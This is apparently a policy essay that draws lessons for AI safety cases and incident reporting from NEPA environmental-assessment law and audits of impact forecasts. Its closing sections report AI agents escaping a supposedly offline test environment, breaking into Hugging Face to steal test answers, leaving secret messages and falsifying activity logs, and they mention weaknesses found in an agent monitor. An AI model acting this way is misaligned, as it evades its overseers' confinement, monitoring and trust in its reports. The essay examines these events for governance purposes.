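Courts had to decide long ago whether a secret project still needs an environmental assessment. In the 1970s the US Navy built ammunition stores that could hold nuclear weapons at West Loch, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. It wrote a short assessment, found no significant effect and did not write a full impact statement. Navy rules forbade it to confirm or deny that it kept nuclear weapons at any particular place. Local objectors sued because the assessment did not cover the risk of a nuclear accident.

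As a compromise, the Ninth Circuit proposed that the Navy write a "hypothetical" impact statement, which would discuss the effects of storing nuclear weapons at West Loch without admitting that the Navy planned to store them there. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), the Supreme Court rejected this idea because nothing in NEPA required such a document.

The justices reasoned that NEPA aims both to make agencies consider environmental effects and to inform the public, and that an agency may sometimes have to consider the effects without informing the public. NEPA makes disclosure subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts properly classified material. If the Navy proposed to store nuclear weapons at West Loch, it would have to write an impact statement for its own use and keep it secret. But no court could find out whether it had done so, because the answer would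 reveal whether the proposal existed.

Secrecy therefore excused the government from publishing an assessment but not from making one, although in this case nobody outside the government could enforce that duty. When a project's existence is public, agencies can publish part of the assessment, because the 1978 rules let them put classified material in an annex. The Ninth Circuit also limited the use of secrecy as an excuse in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had refused to study the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on a planned nuclear waste store at Diablo Canyon in California, partly because it could not discuss the subject openly. The court held that sensitive information might justify withholding the results, but not refusing to consider the risk or to receive evidence from the public.

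An AI law could follow the same pattern by requiring the developer to give an agency the full safety case and publish a version with a confidential annex. Outsiders could submit evidence even about parts they could not read. For example, a virologist who had not seen the developer's test questions could still warn that a certain step in making a weapon has become easier.

The law would also need someone to settle disputes over redactions. When an agency withholds a document under the Freedom of Information Act, a judge can usually read it in private and decide whether an exemption applies. METR can report that Anthropic removed important evidence, but it cannot overrule the company. A regulator that held the full version could order the developer to restore a passage, or at least summarise it. Such a law would still give the public less than some critics want, because the Freedom of Information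 Act also exempts trade secrets.

### Whether staff can talk to reviewers

A company's documents may not record its employees' private doubts, so reviewers also need to speak to staff. A dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain the rules for such conversations are. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

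The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what information the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised. A company may reasonably punish an employee who passes on secrets that an evaluator has no right to see. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, an employee who cannot tell what they are allowed to share has a strong reason to give cautious answers or none. The effect may be strongest on the employees whose doubts would be most useful to a reviewer.

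A written agreement for embedded assessment could reduce this risk. It could list the few subjects staff may not discuss, let them answer any other question without asking a manager, and make the assessor responsible for keeping the answers confidential. It could also require the company to tell the assessor if it disciplines anyone over contact with the review. Whistleblower laws are a weak substitute. California's, for example, does not list conversations with a private evaluator such as METR among the reports it protects.

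### Whether companies act on the findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) is the broadest study of what happens after a reviewer finds a problem. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of those 211, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

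The study found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of those 179 findings, or 86 percent. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company publicly linked it to the finding. The study documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding government action in only one case.

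These figures do not show that companies ignored 86 percent of the problems, because a developer may fix a fault quietly to avoid embarrassment or showing attackers where to look. It may also credit its own research for a change that an outsider prompted. Five days after METR published its November reviews, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than to what it had observed in current models. METR's work may have influenced the decision, but a study that counts only changes explicitly attributed to reviewers would not include it.

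The figures do show that the public can rarely confirm that anything changed. Even a public response may not be enough to confirm it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities in it. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the ones affecting production systems, but METR has not verified this.

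The Belfer study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. NEPA includes a modest response procedure, which requires an agency to answer substantive comments on its draft. An AI law could require a developer to answer each significant finding in writing within a fixed time, by describing a remedy or explaining why none is needed. If publishing the remedy would help attackers, the developer could send the details only to the regulator. To check a remedy, the reviewer would need enough access to repeat the test that exposed the fault.

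## Whether predictions are compared with what happened

Repeating a test can confirm that a developer has fixed a fault, but checking a forecast requires someone to go back later and measure what happened, and usually nobody does. Suppose a mining company predicts that a stream will stay clean, knowing that a worse forecast might lead the Bureau of Land Management to refuse its permit. The prediction has served its purpose once the Bureau approves the mine. If the stream turns acid eight years later, the people who wrote the impact statement have moved on to other projects, and the permit stays in force even though the prediction was wrong.

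*Environmental impact assessment* (1991), an Australian paper on aquatic life, notes that scientists mostly have to predict a project's effects without testing the predictions afterwards. *The Role of Monitoring and Auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Process* (Ahammed, 2007) ranks checks of predictions against outcomes among the weakest parts of impact assessment worldwide. Such checks would let a regulator correct a failing safeguard while a mine is still running. They would also show which consultants forecast poorly, so officials could read their next drafts more sceptically.

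### How accurate impact statements have been

Paul Culhane led one of the first large audits of American environmental impact statements and reported the results in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987). His team found 1,105 forecasts in 29 statements chosen from a random sample filed between 1974 and 1978. Fewer than a quarter of the forecasts contained numbers, and only one gave a numerical probability. The team then looked for evidence on 239 of the predicted impacts.

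Many forecasts were too vague to be proved wrong. Officials predicted that the schools had "sufficient capacity" for new pupils from a housing development in St. Paul, Minnesota. At the local school, that could have been consistent with anything from a fall in enrolment to a doubling. Officials made a more precise forecast for a Virginia housing estate near a police firing range. They saw "no possibility" of bullets overshooting the range, but in April 1983 a few dozen stray bullets hit houses and yards on the estate.

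Ralf Buckley published a national audit of Australian environmental impact statements in 1991, covering only numerical predictions that he could compare with monitoring data. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) covers British projects and draws on site visits, interviews and documents. In *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* (2006), Kuipers, Maest and colleagues studied American metal mines. Earthworks, a group that campaigns against damage from mining, funded the study.

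| Audit | What the auditors could test | Result | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culhane, United States | 239 impacts from 29 statements, with adequate numerical data for 53 percent | 65 close to the forecast, 64 within the range of a vague one | 25 impacts smaller than forecast, 10 larger, 15 inconsistent with the forecast |
| Buckley, Australia | Predictions with numbers and monitoring data | Average accuracy of 44 percent, where 100 is an exact match | Accuracy of 33 percent where the harm was worse than predicted, 53 percent where it was milder |
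| British projects | 488 of 865 predictions from 28 projects | 383 accurate or nearly so | 105 inaccurate, and six impacts that nobody had predicted |
| Kuipers and colleagues, American mines | Water quality at 25 mines | 15 mines broke surface-water standards | 11 of those 15 had predicted little impact once safeguards were in place |

The British success rate depends on whether untestable predictions are included. The auditors judged 79 percent of the testable predictions accurate or nearly so, but these were only 44 percent of all the predictions. Similarly, Culhane's success rate rises from 27 percent to 54 percent if vague forecasts count as successes along with close matches.

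It is hard to tell from Culhane's figures in which direction the forecasts erred, because the figures mix harms with promised benefits. For example, the Army Corps of Engineers deepened a harbour channel in Massachusetts so that larger tankers could use it, and justified the cost by the expected savings on shipping. The power station that received most of the large tankers closed as the work finished, and fewer of them came than before. Culhane also found that forecasts about controversial impacts were the least accurate, which is discouraging because outsiders are most likely to dispute them.

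The mining study gives the clearest evidence of optimistic predictions. Kuipers and colleagues explain that an agency could rarely approve a mine unless its statement predicted acceptable water quality. Nearly every statement did, so almost any error had to be in the mine's favour. Nine of the 25 mines developed acid drainage, and the statements for eight of those had underestimated or ignored the danger. The researchers chose the mines partly because data were available, so the failure rate may not hold for all American mines. Collecting the original assessments alone took them about 16 months.

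Carrying out a promised measure does not guarantee that it reduces harm. In Culhane's audit, agencies and developers mostly carried out the measures they had promised. But Maest and Kuipers report in *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hard Rock Mines* that such measures failed at 16 of the 25 mines they studied. An inspector who confirmed that a mine had built its water treatment plant would still have had to test the water to detect such a failure.

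The auditors disagreed about whether every forecast needs a number. Peter Duinker argued in the Environment Canada volume that a wrong number is better than a statement nobody can test. Culhane replied that Congress passed NEPA to make agencies think about consequences and face public scrutiny, not to supply auditors with data. He considered the St. Paul school forecast perfectly sensible. His argument is fair for an impact statement, which can inform a decision without exact figures. It is weaker for a safety case, because the author asks the reader to accept a risk based on the forecast.

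### New information and old promises

New evidence sometimes appears while a project is still under construction. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), the Supreme Court considered the Elk Creek Dam in Oregon, which the Army Corps of Engineers had partly built. Opponents cited a memo in which two state biologists warned of greater harm to fish downstream, and a soil survey suggesting the water would be muddier than the Corps had predicted.

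The justices held that an agency's duty to take a hard look continues after it approves a project. The agency must supplement its impact statement if two conditions hold:

- Some major federal action still remains.
- The new information shows that this action will affect the environment significantly in a way, or to an extent, that the agency has not already considered.

But the agency first decides whether new information requires a supplement, and a court can overturn that decision only if it is arbitrary. The Corps had asked experts to examine both documents, and the justices allowed it to rely on those experts. The justices worried that an agency could never finish a decision if every new study required a supplement.

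The duty ends when no federal action remains. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the Bureau of Land Management did not have to supplement the impact statement for a land-use plan, because the Bureau had completed its action when it approved the plan. The Ninth Circuit applied the same reasoning in 2013 to a uranium mine in Arizona that the Bureau had approved in 1988. The company stopped work in 1992 and resumed in 2009, but the Bureau owed no new study because its action had ended with the approval. A mine can therefore operate for decades on a forecast that nobody has to revisit, unless the company needs another federal decision, for example to expand.

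Whether anyone can enforce a promise to reduce harm depends largely on where the agency writes it down. If the Bureau makes waste water treatment a condition of the permit, it can order the company to comply or suspend the work. There may be nothing to enforce if the plan appears only in an impact statement. The 1978 rules, now withdrawn, required agencies to put such commitments into permits and carry them out. Residents have less power than the Bureau because, as *Norton* also established, a court can compel an agency only to take a specific action that the law requires, and enforcing a permit is usually discretionary.

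Even a federal reviewer may not learn whether an agency did what it promised. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Office of Inspector General's *The EPA's Comments Improve the Environmental Impact Statement Process* finds that the EPA's comments improve impact statements, but concludes that someone needs to verify that agencies take the actions they agree to.

The easiest promise to verify is a limit that someone measures, because anyone with the readings can tell whether it was kept. When the Corps blasted rock from the Massachusetts channel, it promised that the blasts would not shake the nearest building on shore at more than 0.5 inches per second. It chose an unusually low limit because petroleum tanks stood nearby. A small child jumping on the carpet of a house on shore produced a reading of 0.52. The Corps hired a consultant to measure every blast, and in 36 days of blasting,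 only three readings exceeded 0.23. One reached 0.53, which Culhane's team excused as a rounding error.

### A safety case that can expire

An AI developer could write its safety case in the same way. The top claim in the five-line example cannot be tested directly, but line 4 forecasts that the model will stay below the danger line for a year. The developer could attach numbers and a date to that forecast and state in advance what would prove it wrong.

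Suppose the danger threshold on a test of biological knowledge is 60 points and the model scores 40 at release. The developer expects better prompting to add at most 2 points a month, and its monitoring software to miss at most 5 percent of attempts at misuse. The safety case expires after six months, when the developer expects the model to score at most 52.

| Prediction | Monthly check | Observation that voids the safety case |
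|---|---|---|
| The score rises by at most 2 points a month. | Outside experts repeat the test with the best prompting methods known. | A score above the forecast for that month |
| The software misses at most 5 percent of attempts at misuse. | An outside team stages 200 attempts. | 17 or more misses |
| The model cannot reach the internet from a closed test environment. | An outside team inspects the network logs. | One unauthorised connection |

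The forecast for the third month is a score of at most 46. If the experts measure 52, the model is still well below the danger line of 60, and a developer that compared the score only with that line would see no problem. But the score has risen by 4 points a month, and at that rate it will reach 60 in two more months, before the safety case expires. The failed forecast therefore lets the regulator see the problem while there is still time to add safeguards.

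The limit of 17 misses allows for chance. If the software misses exactly 5 percent of attempts, the team should see about 10 misses in 200 and has only about a 2 percent chance of seeing 17 or more. If the true rate has doubled to 10 percent, the software will fail the check about four times in five. But over six monthly checks, software that works as promised still has about a 13 percent chance of failing at least once. A regulator could reasonably let the developer immediately repeat a failed check before restricting the model.

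A developer could avoid being wrong by predicting only an upper limit, such as a score of "at most 59". The regulator should therefore ask for the developer's best estimate as well as its upper limit, and compare both with later results across several models. METR had to gather evidence inside Anthropic before it could conclude that the company's August report understated how much AI was accelerating research. Dated forecasts would make it harder for a developer to reinterpret its earlier claims, but they would not remove the need for such access.

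A safety case's expiry date also needs a consequence. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, a regulator with the power to reject a safety case could restrict access to the model until the regulator accepts a new one. If anyone can download the model, copies remain in use after the safety case expires, so a developer that plans to publish a model would need to show that it will stay safe for as long as people are likely to use it.

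### Why California did not require a report

An accident can show that a prediction was wrong, and a regulator can learn of accidents through incident reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists evaluating safeguards as one use of these reports. It also counts near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as incidents.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a clear case of a failed prediction. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards and confined the models to an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. AI agents running on the models found an unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.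 A developer may not know about the event that disproves its safety case, so a reporting system should also accept reports from victims.

SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said the breach "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

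The statute's definition helps explain this. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if three conditions hold:

1. The model uses deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
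2. It does so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.
3. The deception demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the breach arguably met the second condition, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not set out to provoke an attack on a real company. When they wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. Later that summer, METR investigators reported that agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception. The third condition is the hardest to meet, because the breach injured nobody and was far from a catastrophe.

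These conditions defeat much of the purpose of reporting, because officials often cannot tell whether a model deceived its developer, or how far the risk has grown, until they have the details that a report should supply. Officials might have learned little even from a mandatory report. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), it must state the date, the nature of the incident and whether it involved a frontier model. An official could not work out from that which safeguard had failed. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words as California.

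GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, treats the breach as evidence of wider gaps. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with one another. OpenAI voluntarily let in outside investigators, but Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had responded.

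Kara recommends that governments:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses, and to incidents during training, testing and internal use;
- require independent investigations of the most serious events;
- make it easier to trace an agent's actions to its developer;
- specify which data developers have to preserve;
- try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly;
- require a plan for fixing each failure, check that the developer carries it out and share the lessons across the industry.

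The recommendation on data will probably get less attention than it deserves. Culhane's team found adequate numerical data for only about half of the impacts it studied, and the British auditors could not test 44 percent of predictions, partly because they lacked data. If an AI developer deleted its logs after a month, investigators would also lack the data to check its predictions.

Broader reporting could give officials more reports than they can read, and a company might look less hard for problems that it would have to disclose. Arnold and Llerena would keep most reports short, let companies combine and anonymise some of them, and reserve heavier duties for the worst events. Support for change may be partly self-interested. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before, and Fortune (2026) cites an expert who thought tougher rules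 might also hinder OpenAI's competitors.

A law could avoid some of the argument over definitions by requiring developers to report any observation that contradicts a prediction in their safety cases. Under the table above, a single unauthorised connection would have triggered a report, even if the agents had deceived no one and done no damage. But developers would then have a reason to predict as little as possible. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar incentive to skip or weaken risk assessments when a law bases reporting on them without setting minimum requirements. So the regulator would have to specify some predictions that every safety case must contain, starting with whether the developer can keep a model inside its test environment.
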